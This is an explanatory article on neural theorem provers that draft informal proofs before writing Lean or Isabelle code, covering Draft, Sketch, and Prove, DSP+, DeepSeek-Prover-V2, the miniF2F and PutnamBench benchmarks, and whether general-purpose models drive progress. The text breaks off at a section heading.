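# Neural theorem provers that reason informally before writing formal proofs

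## How a proof goes from informal idea to checked Lean code

In a neural theorem prover, a language model writes mathematical proofs and a second program, called a proof assistant, checks them. The proof assistants most relevant here are Lean and Isabelle. Mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, in ordinary prose and formulas, which a trained reader can follow but no program can check directly. A formal proof spells out the argument in the proof assistant's language, and the proof assistant accepts or rejects it.

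Language models have far more informal mathematics to learn from than formal. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) puts the largest collection of formal proofs, written in Isabelle, at under 0.6 gigabytes. Its method, which many later provers extended, uses a language model to turn an informal proof into the outline of a formal one. Formal provers have improved quickly since then, and so have general-purpose language models, which are not trained specifically for a proof assistant. How much of the provers' improvement comes from better general-purpose models is an open question, and nearly every system in the field offers some evidence.

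### What Lean checks

To prove a theorem in Lean, a user first states it in Lean's language, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a shared library that also contains proved theorems. Lean then displays a goal, which consists of the statement still to prove and the hypotheses available for proving it. The user writes commands called tactics, each of which either closes the goal or replaces it with simpler ones. The proof is complete when no goals remain (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, *PutnamBench*, 2024).

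Tactics can be long, complicated programs, and some of them surely have bugs. These bugs do little harm because a tactic cannot establish a theorem on its own. It must produce a full record of logical steps, which a small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks against the rules of Lean's logic. The kernel checks every proof the same way, even one that a language model guessed or copied.

A user has to trust the kernel, and the kernel is small enough for other people to rebuild. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker, written in Lean itself. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the original C++ version and can verify all of Mathlib. An error in one checker therefore has a fair chance of causing a disagreement with the other.

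Lean also lets a user write the keyword `sorry` in place of a missing proof. The file still compiles, with a warning, so the user can settle the outline first. A proof that still contains `sorry` does not count, and the `sorry` is easy to find. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean turns each `sorry` into an axiom named `sorryAx`, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from earlier results. A finished proof should depend on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Isabelle also has `sorry`, as well as `oops`, which abandons a proof. Jiang and colleagues counted a proof as valid only if it contained neither and Isabelle verified it.

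Proofs written by a model need more caution than a colleague's. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones, because code in a Lean file can run arbitrary actions while Lean builds it. For high-stakes proofs, it recommends comparator, a tool that builds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel and compares the proved statement with a trusted copy. According to its page on Reservoir, the registry of Lean packages, comparator can also run a second kernel. In May 2025, Rute (2025) asked in *What are all the checks in Mathlib* how Mathlib guards against hidden axioms, theorems that never reach Lean's environment and statements that differ from the expected ones. He was writing after what he called the bug found by DeepSeek.

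### One inequality in three stages

The problem is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. Jiang and colleagues present it with an Isabelle outline that nests five intermediate claims inside a sixth. Two intermediate claims are enough in a Lean version.

**The informal proof.** Subtract 10a from the right-hand side and complete the square:

28a² + 1 − 10a = 28(a − 5/28)² + 3/28.

A square is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least 3/28. The difference is therefore positive, and the inequality holds.

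A reader can check the equation by expanding it. The squared term expands to 28a² − 10a + 25/28, and adding 3/28 makes the constant 1. The informal proof leaves this check to the reader, which a formal proof cannot do.

**The formal sketch.** A formal sketch is a formal proof that states its intermediate claims without yet proving them.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem ten_a_le (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
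  have h₁ : 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 - 10 * a
      = 28 * (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 + 3 / 28 := by
    sorry
  have h₂ : 0 ≤ 28 * (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 + 3 / 28 := by
    sorry
  linarith
```

The `theorem` line states the result for a real number `a`. Each `have` introduces a subgoal, an intermediate claim that needs its own proof. The last line calls `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, which derives the theorem from `h₁` and `h₂`.

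At this point, Lean has checked that the theorem follows from the two claims, but it has not checked the claims themselves. If the author had typed 5/14 instead of 5/28 throughout, the sketch would still compile, but nobody could fill the first gap because the equation would be false.

**The finished proof.** Here the same sketch has a tactic in place of each `sorry`.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem ten_a_le (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
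  have h₁ : 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 - 10 * a
      = 28 * (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 + 3 / 28 := by
    ring
  have h₂ : 0 ≤ 28 * (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 + 3 / 28 := by
    positivity
  linarith
```

The tactic `ring` proves equations that follow from expanding brackets and collecting terms. The tactic `positivity` uses the form of an expression, here an even power times a positive number plus another positive number, to prove that it cannot be negative. The same two tactics prove a fourth-degree inequality in the forum thread *How does nlinarith prove this conclusion?*, begun by Zhu (2025).

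An experienced Lean user would skip the sketch. The tactic `nlinarith`, which also multiplies hypotheses together, can prove the whole theorem in one line if the user supplies the hint that (a − 5/28)² is nonnegative. Tang (2024) posted a similar inequality, provable with a similar hint, in *How does nlinarith work?*. But the user still has to find the number 5/28, which comes from completing the square. On harder problems, no single tactic proves the theorem, and most of the work is choosing the intermediate claims.

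Depending on the system, a person or a model writes the informal proof, and ordinary automation or a specialised prover tries to fill the gaps in the formal sketch. A specialised prover is a model trained further to write proofs for one proof assistant. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) prompt the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 for a sketch whose `have` claims end in `sorry`, then pass these gaps to a smaller prover.

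Some sketches help much more than others. In an example that Ren and colleagues print for a problem from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the model's prose splits the problem into three cases, but its Lean sketch has four claims: three easy bounds on the variables and the theorem itself, repeated word for word. The sketch is valid Lean, but almost all of the difficulty remains in proving the last claim.

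### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement. Nothing in Lean checks the formal statement against the problem that somebody had in mind.

One of the Lean statements that Ren and colleagues repaired was false because of a misplaced bracket. The problem asks for a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The bracket closed too early, leaving the "+ 1" in "2k + 1" outside the sum, so Lean read the left-hand side as (0 + 2 + … + 2(n − 1)) + 1. This equals n² − n + 1, which is n² only when n is 1, so no prover could prove the statement.

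Mistakes that make a formal statement easier than the original problem are worse than those that make it harder, because they give a prover credit for work it didn't do. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) corrected more than 300 Lean statements in a standard set of 488 competition problems. Sixteen problems had been unprovable as formalized. Many others were too easy because the Lean statement dropped part of the question, added a helpful assumption, or covered only nonnegative real numbers when the original covered all real numbers.

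Ospanov and colleagues then considered a system competing in a mathematical Olympiad, which would have to read each problem in English, translate it into Lean (autoformalization) and prove the translation. They paired a translation model, the Kimina autoformalizer, with the specialised prover Goedel-V2 and ran them on the original test problems. The pair scored 77.5% when every proof that Lean accepted was counted. Human experts then compared the theorems with the original problems and, much as an Olympiad jury would, gave no credit for excessively simplified ones. The score fell to 49.2%, although the rejected proofs were correct proofs of the simplified theorems.

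In most of the experiments that follow, people write the formal statements beforehand and the prover only has to prove them. The experiments therefore don't test whether the prover can translate informal statements into formal ones, but mistakes in the formal statements can affect the results.

### miniF2F, PutnamBench and pass@k

Zheng, Han and Polu introduced miniF2F, the problem set that Ospanov and colleagues corrected, in *MiniF2F* (2021). They formalized the statements by hand in several proof assistants and split them at random into a validation set and a test set of 244 each, with a similar mix of problems. By Jiang and colleagues' count, 260 of the 488 problems come from MATH, a collection of school mathematics problems, 160 come from competitions (the American AMC and AIME, and the IMO), and 68 are custom problems of similar difficulty. Developers may train on the validation set,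 and people nearly always quote scores for the test set.

Those miniF2F scores depend on the version of the benchmark, and several corrected versions are in circulation. Goedel-V2 proves 82.0% of the original test statements but 74.2% of those in the easier of the two revised versions by Ospanov and colleagues. The benchmark also leaves little room to measure further progress, and *Ax-Prover* already described it as saturated in October 2025.

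PutnamBench is harder because its problems come from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition for undergraduates in North America, and they cover subjects such as analysis and abstract algebra that school competitions leave out. Tsoukalas and colleagues released it with 640 problems in Lean and Isabelle, most of them also in a third proof assistant, Coq (now Rocq). Formalizing one problem in one language took them about 25 minutes on average, and a second person checked each result. The Lean set has since grown. Ren and colleagues used 658 problems and *Ax-Prover* used 660, so published scores have different denominators.

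About 60% of Putnam problems require the contestant to find an answer before proving it correct. PutnamBench stores the answer separately from the theorem, so testers can withhold it. Testers usually give the prover the answer, which makes the problem easier, sometimes much easier.

In the first PutnamBench results, OpenAI's GPT-4, given ten attempts per problem and a few worked examples, proved one of 640 Lean theorems. ReProver, a model fine-tuned for Lean, proved none. The theorem GPT-4 proved states that for all integers a and b of at least 2 there are positive integers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. GPT-4 set x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, then used the tactics `linarith` and `ring` to finish the proof. A difference of one problem is too small to rank the two kinds of model. Tsoukalas and colleagues found no earlier formal proofs of these problems that a model could have memorized,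 but they accept that training on the published informal solutions might help indirectly. That possibility matters when explaining progress, because general-purpose models have many chances to encounter such solutions in training.

Scores on both benchmarks depend on how often the prover may try. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is a valid proof. If a single attempt at some problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

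1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³², or about 27.5%. A prover that fails on almost every attempt can therefore reach a respectable success rate if it is given enough of them. This is legitimate because Lean checks the attempts automatically, so no person has to search for the correct proof.

The chance p that an attempt succeeds varies from problem to problem. The largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proves 61.9% of the miniF2F test set with one attempt per problem, 82.4% with 32, 86.6% with 1,024 and 88.9% with 8,192. If every problem had a 61.9% chance per attempt, 32 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Evidently the model solves many problems easily and has almost no chance on some others.

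Comparing whole-proof and step-level provers by k also needs some care, because the computation per attempt differs. A whole-proof prover writes a complete proof in one output, which counts as one attempt. A step-level prover chooses one proof step at a time and searches over the results, so a single attempt may call the model thousands of times. Ren and colleagues list a budget of 2,048 × 2 × 600 for one step-level prover and budgets of 32 for some whole-proof provers.

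### Training with the checker as judge

Lean is useful during training for the same reason. In expert iteration, developers have the current model attempt problems it has not yet solved, train it on the proofs that Lean accepts, and repeat with the improved model, which may solve a few more problems each round. Reinforcement learning also uses failed proofs. In the version that Ren and colleagues describe, the model writes 32 proofs for each theorem, each proof gets a reward of 1 if Lean verifies it and 0 if not, and training makes the proofs that score above their group's average more likely. They chose hard theorems that the model could sometimes prove, which makes sense because if all 32 proofs fail, none scores above the average. No person has to grade the proofs, but a proof still gets a reward of 1 if the formal statement oversimplifies the intended theorem.

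### The dependence claim

The dependence claim is that formal provers improve mostly because the general-purpose models behind them get better at mathematics in general, while formal training, search and tools mainly turn that ability into Lean code. If the claim is wrong, these additions account for much of the progress. Three kinds of evidence bear on the question, and all are easy to misread.

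Jiang and colleagues tested their Isabelle system on the miniF2F test set. It solved 39.3% of the problems with informal proofs written by people and 34.0% without any informal proofs. Codex, an OpenAI model for code with no special training in Isabelle, wrote the formal sketches in both runs, so the difference of 5.3 points does not measure the language model's contribution. Isabelle's own automation solved 20.9% with no language model. Codex therefore added about 13 points without informal proofs, although it had 100 attempts per problem.

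Removing the draft may not remove the informal reasoning. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has a mode that skips the chain of thought, the natural-language reasoning a model writes before its answer. Ren and colleagues noticed that in this mode the larger of their two models often added short English comments to its Lean code, and these seemed to partly serve the same purpose as the chain of thought.

One way to test whether general ability matters is to swap in a stronger general-purpose model, keep the rest of the system fixed, and see whether the score rises. Jiang and colleagues did this for the informal drafts, using three sizes of Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text. The test score rose from 35.3% with the smallest model to 37.7% with the middle one and 38.9% with the largest, a real but modest gain for models that differ almost seventyfold in size. Jiang and colleagues suspected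 that the later stages had become the limit, since Codex still wrote every sketch and the same automation filled every gap. A flat curve in such an experiment can mean that general ability hardly matters, or that the experimenters upgraded a part that wasn't limiting the score.

If a general-purpose model matched specialised provers on the same problems, with the same tools and a similar budget, that would be strong evidence for the dependence claim. A win for the specialised provers is harder to interpret, because they usually begin as general-purpose models. The largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2, for example, is a version of DeepSeek-V3 with further training, so its score reflects both the original model and the added training. The gap between the two models' scores on the same formal task is more informative.

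Ren and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 solved 8 of 15 recent AIME problems in prose, while their prover formally proved 6 of the same 15. They conclude that the gap between informal and formal reasoning is narrowing substantially. But the two systems had different tasks. DeepSeek-V3 only had to reach the right final answer by majority vote over 16 samples, regardless of its reasoning. The prover was given the answer in the theorem statement and had up to 512 attempts, but it had to produce a complete proof.

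## Draft, Sketch, and Prove: translating an informal proof into a sketch

Jiang and colleagues trained no new model for Draft, Sketch, and Prove. They used existing language models for the drafts and sketches, and Isabelle's ordinary automation for the subgoals. Most language-model provers of the time were step-level provers, which called their models so often that the models had to be small, usually under a billion parameters. Draft, Sketch, and Prove makes only about a hundred sketches per problem, so it can use a much larger model. Many later systems kept this division of labour between sketching and proving subgoals, though Seed-Prover, a 2025 system from ByteDance, explicitly departed from it.

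### The three stages

The method starts from two versions of the same problem, one in English and one in Isabelle. Jiang and colleagues compared human drafts with drafts by language models. Each problem had one human draft, which they took from the MATH dataset or the Art of Problem Solving website, or wrote themselves if the problem was custom. Codex or one of three sizes of Minerva wrote the model drafts, 100 per problem. Nobody checks the drafts at this stage, since a draft only has to lead to a useful sketch.

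Codex then writes the sketch by continuing a pattern. Its prompt contains three worked examples, each made up of an informal statement, an informal proof, a formal statement and a formal sketch, followed by the first three items for the new problem. Jiang and colleagues prepared 20 examples by hand, half of them algebra and half number theory. They drew three at random for each prompt, from the matching subject if the problem's name revealed it. The random draw varied the sketches. Without it, an identical prompt would have produced an identical sketch, because they set Codex to pick the most likely next token every time. Each problem got 100 sketches, either all from the single human proof or one from each of the 100 model drafts.

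The worked examples also contain comments. Each comment gives the sentence of the informal proof that the Isabelle lines below it formalize, and Codex imitates this layout. The comments keep the translation aligned with the draft. Removing them lowered the score on the miniF2F test set from 39.3% to 36.5%.

In the last stage, a program tries 11 common tactics on each subgoal, with a limit of 10 seconds per tactic. If all of them fail, it runs Sledgehammer, an automation tool for Isabelle, for up to two minutes. The attempt fails if any subgoal remains unproved.

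### Sledgehammer

Isabelle's usual logic is higher-order, so a statement can be about all functions or all sets, as well as all numbers. The fastest automatic provers work in simpler logics. Sledgehammer translates the goal into those logics and passes it to five outside programs (E, CVC4, Z3, Vampire and SPASS). When one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer rebuilds it with Isabelle's own proof methods, so nobody has to trust the outside program.

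In a small example from Jiang and colleagues, a user claims that if 4 divides a, then 2 divides a, and calls Sledgehammer. Sledgehammer returns a one-line proof that cites the library facts that divisibility is transitive and that 4 is even. Neither the user nor a language model writing a sketch needs to know the names of these facts.

Jiang and colleagues chose Isabelle partly for Sledgehammer, which they considered more effective than the automation in other proof assistants. Isabelle also suits sketches because its users often write a proof as a list of intermediate claims and then look for a proof of each.

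The first problem of the first IMO, in 1959, shows how the stages fit together. The contestant must prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is irreducible for every natural number n. A draft by the middle-sized Minerva model applies the Euclidean algorithm and writes out the two divisions:

21n + 4 = 1 · (14n + 3) + (7n + 1)

14n + 3 = 2 · (7n + 1) + 1.

The last remainder is 1, so the numerator and the denominator have no common factor. Codex copied both equations into its sketch as subgoals, and the simple tactic `auto` proved them. The step from the equations to the greatest common divisor was harder, and Sledgehammer proved it with about ten library facts that appear in neither the draft nor the sketch.

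The human solution to the same problem is correct and shorter than Minerva's, but it did not lead to a formal proof. It uses the same algorithm but writes (a, b) for the greatest common divisor of a and b, as many textbooks do, and Codex copied this notation into the sketch. In Isabelle, (a, b) is an ordered pair, so the sketch claimed that two different pairs were equal, which no prover can prove.

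### The scores of 2022

These results are still useful to compare, though later systems have long surpassed them. All rows use Isabelle, and Codex gets 100 attempts per problem in every row that involves it.

| Set-up | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| 11 tactics and Sledgehammer, no language model | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| Full method, human drafts | 42.6% | 39.3% |
| Full method, drafts by Minerva 540B | 42.6% | 38.9% |
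| Full method, drafts by Minerva 62B | 43.9% | 37.7% |
| Full method, drafts by Minerva 8B | 40.6% | 35.3% |
| Full method, drafts by Codex | 40.6% | 35.3% |
| No informal proofs | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| No automation: Codex writes the whole proof from a human draft | 32.8% | 30.3% |

Most of the method's improvement over Sledgehammer did not require an informal proof. On the test set, the method gains 18.4 points with human-written informal proofs and 13.1 points without any. The share that remains is larger on the validation set, where the gains are 24.6 and 20.9 points.

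Informal reasoning can still matter despite this result. Codex still wrote the sketch, and Jiang and colleagues note that an Isabelle sketch resembles an informal proof, since it states claims in the order a mathematician might argue them. So Codex could do much of the drafting while it wrote the sketch. The scores also don't separate general mathematical ability from knowledge of Isabelle.

Codex's own drafts allow a cleaner comparison, because the same model writes the sketch with and without a draft. Across both sets, the method proved 185 of the 488 problems when Codex first wrote out the argument in English and 178 when it did not, a gain of seven. With human drafts, the gain was 22. The human solutions add mathematics that Codex may not have been able to produce, so at least part of their benefit comes from their content rather than the extra step.

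Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The 62B Minerva model does better than the 540B model on one set and worse on the other, and each leads to 199 proofs overall. *ProofAug* (2025), which presents a later Isabelle method with a similar set-up, also reports that Sledgehammer and some tactics don't always return the same result under the same conditions.

The bottom row shows the result of removing the automation instead of the draft, so that Codex had to write complete proofs. It proved 30.3% of the test set, 9.0 points less than the full method but well above the automation alone. Codex could choose the intermediate claims but often failed on the details, many of which the automation could settle. The automation rarely found the claims on its own. With seven sketches per problem, the full method matched what Codex achieved with 100 complete proofs.

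Jiang and colleagues also compared their method with Thor, a prover that combines Sledgehammer with a language model and proof search. Thor proved 29.9% of the test set, or 35.2% after expert iteration on machine-translated problems. Codex had no special training in Isabelle, yet it reached 38.9% with drafts by the largest Minerva model. This supports the dependence claim only weakly, because models as large as Codex and Minerva have an advantage over small search-based provers regardless of their training.

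Memorization could also explain the gains. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Codex could not have memorized miniF2F's problems and proofs, because its training data predate the benchmark's release. Their argument is convincing for the formal statements, but published informal solutions may still have helped, as with PutnamBench.

### Valid proofs from flawed drafts

Isabelle checks only the finished proof, not the draft, so a wrong draft can lead to a valid proof. To find out how often this happens, Jiang and colleagues read 50 Minerva drafts of different problems, chosen at random from those that had led to valid proofs. Twenty-nine were entirely correct, sixteen contained an identifiable wrong step, and five were nonsense that only rephrased the conclusion.

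For 13 of the 21 flawed drafts, the sketch used little of the draft, and the automation found the proof. One of these drafts was supposed to show that 1529 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 6, but its only justification was that this holds by definition. Codex's sketch contained only the claim, with no further steps, and `auto` computed the answer.

In the other eight cases, Codex left out the wrong step or corrected it. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that Codex had some understanding of the mathematics and did more than translate. One of their examples, Bernoulli's inequality, is weaker evidence than it looks. It states that if x > −1, then 1 + nx ≤ (1 + x)ⁿ for every natural number n. Minerva tried induction from n = 1 and then made algebra mistakes. Codex correctly started from n = 0 instead, because Isabelle's natural numbers include 0. But for the main step of the induction,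 Sledgehammer cited `Bernoulli_inequality`, a theorem in Isabelle's library that already gives the result, so the proof needed neither Minerva's algebra nor much help from Codex.

Jiang and colleagues then set aside the problems that the automation could solve without a sketch. Of the 50 drafts, 27 remained, of which 21 were correct and six had small errors. The other 15 flawed drafts, including all the nonsensical ones, were for problems that needed no draft. Because the sample includes only drafts that led to a successful proof, it cannot be used to estimate how often a correct draft fails.

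A valid formal proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that the informal proof behind it was correct, which matters to anyone who wants to use a proof assistant to check informal mathematics. Even after Jiang and colleagues removed the easy problems, about one in five of the drafts that had led to a valid formal proof contained an error.

### Where the bottleneck was

The two larger Minerva models led to equally many proofs, so Jiang and colleagues inferred that the bottleneck had moved from drafting to sketching and proving. The results with human drafts are stronger evidence for this, because the method still failed on 148 of the 244 test problems when it had a human solution to every one. When a written solution doesn't lead to a formal proof, the trouble lies mostly in translating it or in filling the gaps in the sketch. For example, the human solution to the 1959 IMO problem was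 sound, but its notation caused trouble.

Variety in the drafts continued to help. When Jiang and colleagues doubled the budget to 200 sketches per problem, they proved 203 problems across both sets using human drafts and 209 using drafts by the largest Minerva model. All 200 sketches of a problem used the same human solution, whereas Minerva supplied 100 different drafts, some of them wrong. With a fixed number of sketches, it also worked best to write more drafts and fewer sketches of each.

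If the inference is right, using a more capable model only for drafting should change little, while using one for the sketches, or a stronger prover to fill the gaps, should help more. Later experiments tried all three changes.

### The same method with newer models

*Pantograph* (2024), which introduces a tool for connecting language models to Lean 4, includes an early trial of Draft, Sketch, and Prove. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the draft and the sketch, and the system used three Lean tactics (`aesop`, `simp` and `linarith`) to try to fill the gaps. With one sketch per problem, it proved 14.7% of the miniF2F test set. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers, raised this to 16.0%. On the validation set, however, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, at 10.9% against 12.7%. Using three sketches per problem instead of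 one improved the test score far more than changing the model, raising GPT-4o's result to 28.4%.

These scores are lower than those of 2022, but they come from one to three sketches per problem instead of 100, and none of the three Lean tactics is equivalent to Sledgehammer. `aesop` searches through combinations of known rules, but it closes fewer gaps. The method's score depends on its automation as much as on its language model.

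The old prompts also don't suit newer models, because Codex continued a text, whereas later models are designed to follow instructions in a conversation. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) describes new prompts for a rerun in Isabelle with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. These prompts include an instruction in capital letters always to use Sledgehammer, because GPT-4o-mini otherwise avoided it. The rerun therefore could not be identical to the original, and the new prompts may account for part of any difference in scores.

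*HybridProver* (2025) instead keeps Isabelle and trains language models for it. One fine-tuned model writes whole proofs and another chooses tactics. On the miniF2F test set, the first proves 45.9% of the problems, the second proves 39.3%, and at least one of them succeeds on 49.6%. The best version reaches 71.3% by stripping the details from the whole proofs and using what remains as sketches, which the tactic model helps to complete. Up to 90% of these sketches pass Isabelle's check with their gaps still unfilled, though a sketch that passes can still contain false or unhelpful subgoals. The large gain from better gap-filling is consistent with the bottleneck that Jiang and colleagues suspected three years earlier.

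### DSP+

The most thorough revival is DSP+, which Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) built for Lean 4 and described in *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models*. They trained no models themselves, yet DSP+ came close to the best specialised provers of mid-2025. Better general-purpose models may explain part of this result, which would support the dependence claim, but Cao and colleagues also changed all three stages and used an existing specialised prover as one component.

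In DSP+, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, writes the draft from the formal statement alone. Its reasoning averages nearly 5,700 tokens, but DSP+ discards this and keeps a short list of steps. The model is prompted to write one equation per step and no explanation.

DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model behind DeepSeek-Prover-V2, turns the list into a Lean sketch. For each subgoal, it also selects the earlier claims that should be enough to prove it. Long lists of irrelevant hypotheses make a subgoal harder for both models and automation, so DSP+ first hides everything that DeepSeek-V3 did not select. Since DeepSeek-V3 sometimes selects the wrong claims, DSP+ uses the rest of its budget to search with all hypotheses.

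The sketch model gets no feedback from Lean, and its sketches often contain errors. DSP+ repairs them by rule instead of asking for a new sketch. If Lean rejects the statement of a subgoal, DSP+ removes it together with the lines that depend on it. If Lean accepts the statement but a line of its proof is wrong, DSP+ replaces the faulty part with `sorry`. On average, 84.2% of the lines in DeepSeek-V3's sketches remain after these repairs. Removing either the repairs or the named claims lowered the score considerably.

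BFS-Prover, a step-level prover with 7 billion parameters, fills the gaps. It proposes Lean tactics, and `aesop` organizes the search over them. This stage replaces Sledgehammer and requires a lot of compute, since one run through the three stages calls BFS-Prover about 1,500 times on average.

One of its successes was the first problem of the 2019 IMO, which Cao and colleagues say no earlier prover had solved. The task is to find all functions f from the integers to the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. QwQ's draft first sets a to 0, then to 1, and compares the results:

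f(0) + 2f(b) = f(f(b))

f(2) + 2f(b) = f(f(b + 1)) = f(0) + 2f(b + 1).

The second line gives f(b + 1) − f(b) = (f(2) − f(0))/2, which does not depend on b. So f grows by the same amount m at every step, and f(z) = mz + c. Substituting this into the original equation shows that either f is zero everywhere or m = 2 and c is arbitrary. DeepSeek-V3 skipped one step of the draft, and some of its Lean lines were wrong, but the repairs removed those lines and BFS-Prover filled the remaining gaps. The draft gives no proof that constant growth makes f linear. Proving this in Lean needs an induction over the positive and negative integers, which the search found.

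A bad draft can still ruin an attempt. One problem from the 1977 IMO is to prove that f(n) = n for any function f on the positive integers with f(n + 1) > f(f(n)). One of QwQ's drafts begins by stating f(1) = 1 without proof, although proving it is a large part of the difficulty. Cao and colleagues describe the later stages as faithful to the draft, so those stages cannot supply a missing idea. Other failures come from subgoals that look trivial on paper, such as listing the divisors of 81 or showing that π exceeds 3.1415.

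### What the new models contributed

With 1,024 attempts per problem, DSP+ proved 79.5% of the miniF2F test set. The score rose to 80.7% when DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, wrote the drafts. Kimina-Prover Preview, a specialised prover with 72 billion parameters, got the same score with 8,192 attempts. Six configurations of DSP+ together proved 83.6%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 86.6% with 1,024 attempts, and its lead was wider on harder problems. With 128 attempts per problem on PutnamBench, DSP+ proved 24 of 644 theorems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 33 of 658.

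Experiments with 128 attempts on miniF2F show how much the parts contributed. Cao and colleagues report two of the scores below directly. The other three follow from their counts of the problems each configuration gained and lost relative to the 194 that the standard version solved in 1,024 attempts.

| Draft | Sketch | Gaps | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | BFS-Prover | 74.2% |
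| QwQ-32B, free format | DeepSeek-V3 | BFS-Prover | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | BFS-Prover | 76.2% |
| None | DeepSeek-V3 | BFS-Prover | 71.7% |
| QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | Common tactics only | 47.5% |

By 2025, a separate draft helped only a little. Leaving it out meant six fewer problems solved, a drop of 2.5 points, compared with a drop of 5.3 points when the human draft was left out in 2022. Cao and colleagues explain the small drop by saying that DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that wrote the sketch, could produce a good one directly from the theorem. Human solutions, which had improved the overall result in 2022, no longer did.

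Replacing BFS-Prover with common tactics lowers the score by 26.7 points, more than ten times as much. This version is the closest to the original design, though it keeps the new repairs and named claims. It scores 47.5%, compared with 38.9% for the best model drafts in 2022. The true effect of better language models is probably larger than this 8.6-point difference, because Lean's tactics are weaker than Sledgehammer. Better general-purpose models improved the old method, but it came near the specialised provers only when a specialised prover filled the gaps.

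But BFS-Prover accounts for only part of the result. On its own, it had proved 70.8% of the test set with a budget of 2,048 × 2 × 600, or up to about 2.5 million proposed tactics per problem. DSP+ proved 74.2% with 128 attempts per problem, which amount to roughly 190,000 calls to BFS-Prover. The comparison is loose because many searches never reach the 2.5 million limit, but it suggests that a good sketch greatly reduces the search needed. The two general-purpose models split a theorem into pieces that a small prover can handle, and the prover then supplies Lean proofs that they could not reliably write. When Cao and colleagues tried drafting and sketching without a step prover, the system solved fewer problems than DeepSeek-V3 did alone.

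The sketches had another use. Because DSP+ leaves unproved subgoals visible, Cao and colleagues could look for the exact point at which a proof broke down, and they found eight faulty statements in miniF2F this way. In one of them, a positive integer n satisfies

log₂(log₁₆ n) = log₄(log₄ n),

and the task is to show that its digits add up to 13. The intended answer is 256. Lean defines the logarithm of 0 as 0, so n = 1 also satisfies the equation, and its digits add up to 1. The sketch failed at the step that splits the logarithm of a quotient, which is only valid if log₄ n is not zero.

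DSP+ is therefore mixed evidence for the dependence claim. General-purpose models had taken over the planning so fully that neither human solutions nor separate drafts made much difference, but more than a third of the score at 128 attempts depended on a model trained to write Lean tactics. That share may not be permanent, since Cao and colleagues tested only BFS-Prover and common tactics in the last stage. Their experiments don't show how many of the subgoals a general-purpose model could have proved if given them one at a time.

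## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and its rivals: training one model to reason and to write Lean

DSP+ uses one model to draft, another to sketch and a third to fill the gaps. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of April 2025, is a single model that does all three. Ren and colleagues first ran a pipeline much like Draft, Sketch, and Prove to collect training examples, each with informal reasoning followed by a valid Lean proof. They then trained the model to write the reasoning and the complete proof in a single output.

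### How the pipeline makes training examples

The pipeline starts with DeepSeek-V3, which reasons about a theorem in prose and then writes a formal sketch. Ren and colleagues asked V3 only for this sketch because general-purpose models struggled to write complete Lean proofs.

A program then turns each subgoal into a separate theorem, with the earlier subgoals as premises. In the sketch for 10a ≤ 28a² + 1, the second claim is that 28(a − 5/28)² + 3/28 is not negative. As a separate theorem, it would have the first claim, the completed square, as a hypothesis. The prover can use that hypothesis before anyone has proved it, because the finished proof will establish the claims in order.

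A specialised prover with 7 billion parameters attempts these smaller theorems. V3 has 671 billion, so using it for the search would take far more compute. If the small prover proves every subgoal, inserting those proofs into the sketch completes the proof of the original theorem.

Ren and colleagues also added the subgoals to the training problems, each in two versions, one with the earlier subgoals as premises and one without. Expert iteration gains little from hard theorems because most attempts at them fail. Subgoals are easier, so they produce more proofs to train on.

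The DeepSeek team built the reasoning examples from problems that the 7B prover could not solve in one go but whose subgoals it had all proved. They attached the assembled proof to V3's reasoning about the same problem. The pipeline yielded only hundreds of these examples, and in each one the 7B prover had needed the informal plan to succeed.

### Training the model

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, the version of V3 before it was trained as an assistant. They used the reasoning examples and a larger set of Lean proofs without reasoning, collected through expert iteration. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, basing the reward on whether Lean accepted the proof.

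During reinforcement learning, the model often planned one set of lemmas and then wrote a proof with a different structure. Ren and colleagues therefore added a second reward early in training that penalised proofs for omitting any of the planned `have` claims. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, but they give no scores comparing results with and without it.

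DeepSeek also trained a smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 7 billion parameters. They started with the base model of their previous Lean prover, trained it on proofs that the large model had written during reinforcement learning, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to it.

### From prose to Lean in one output

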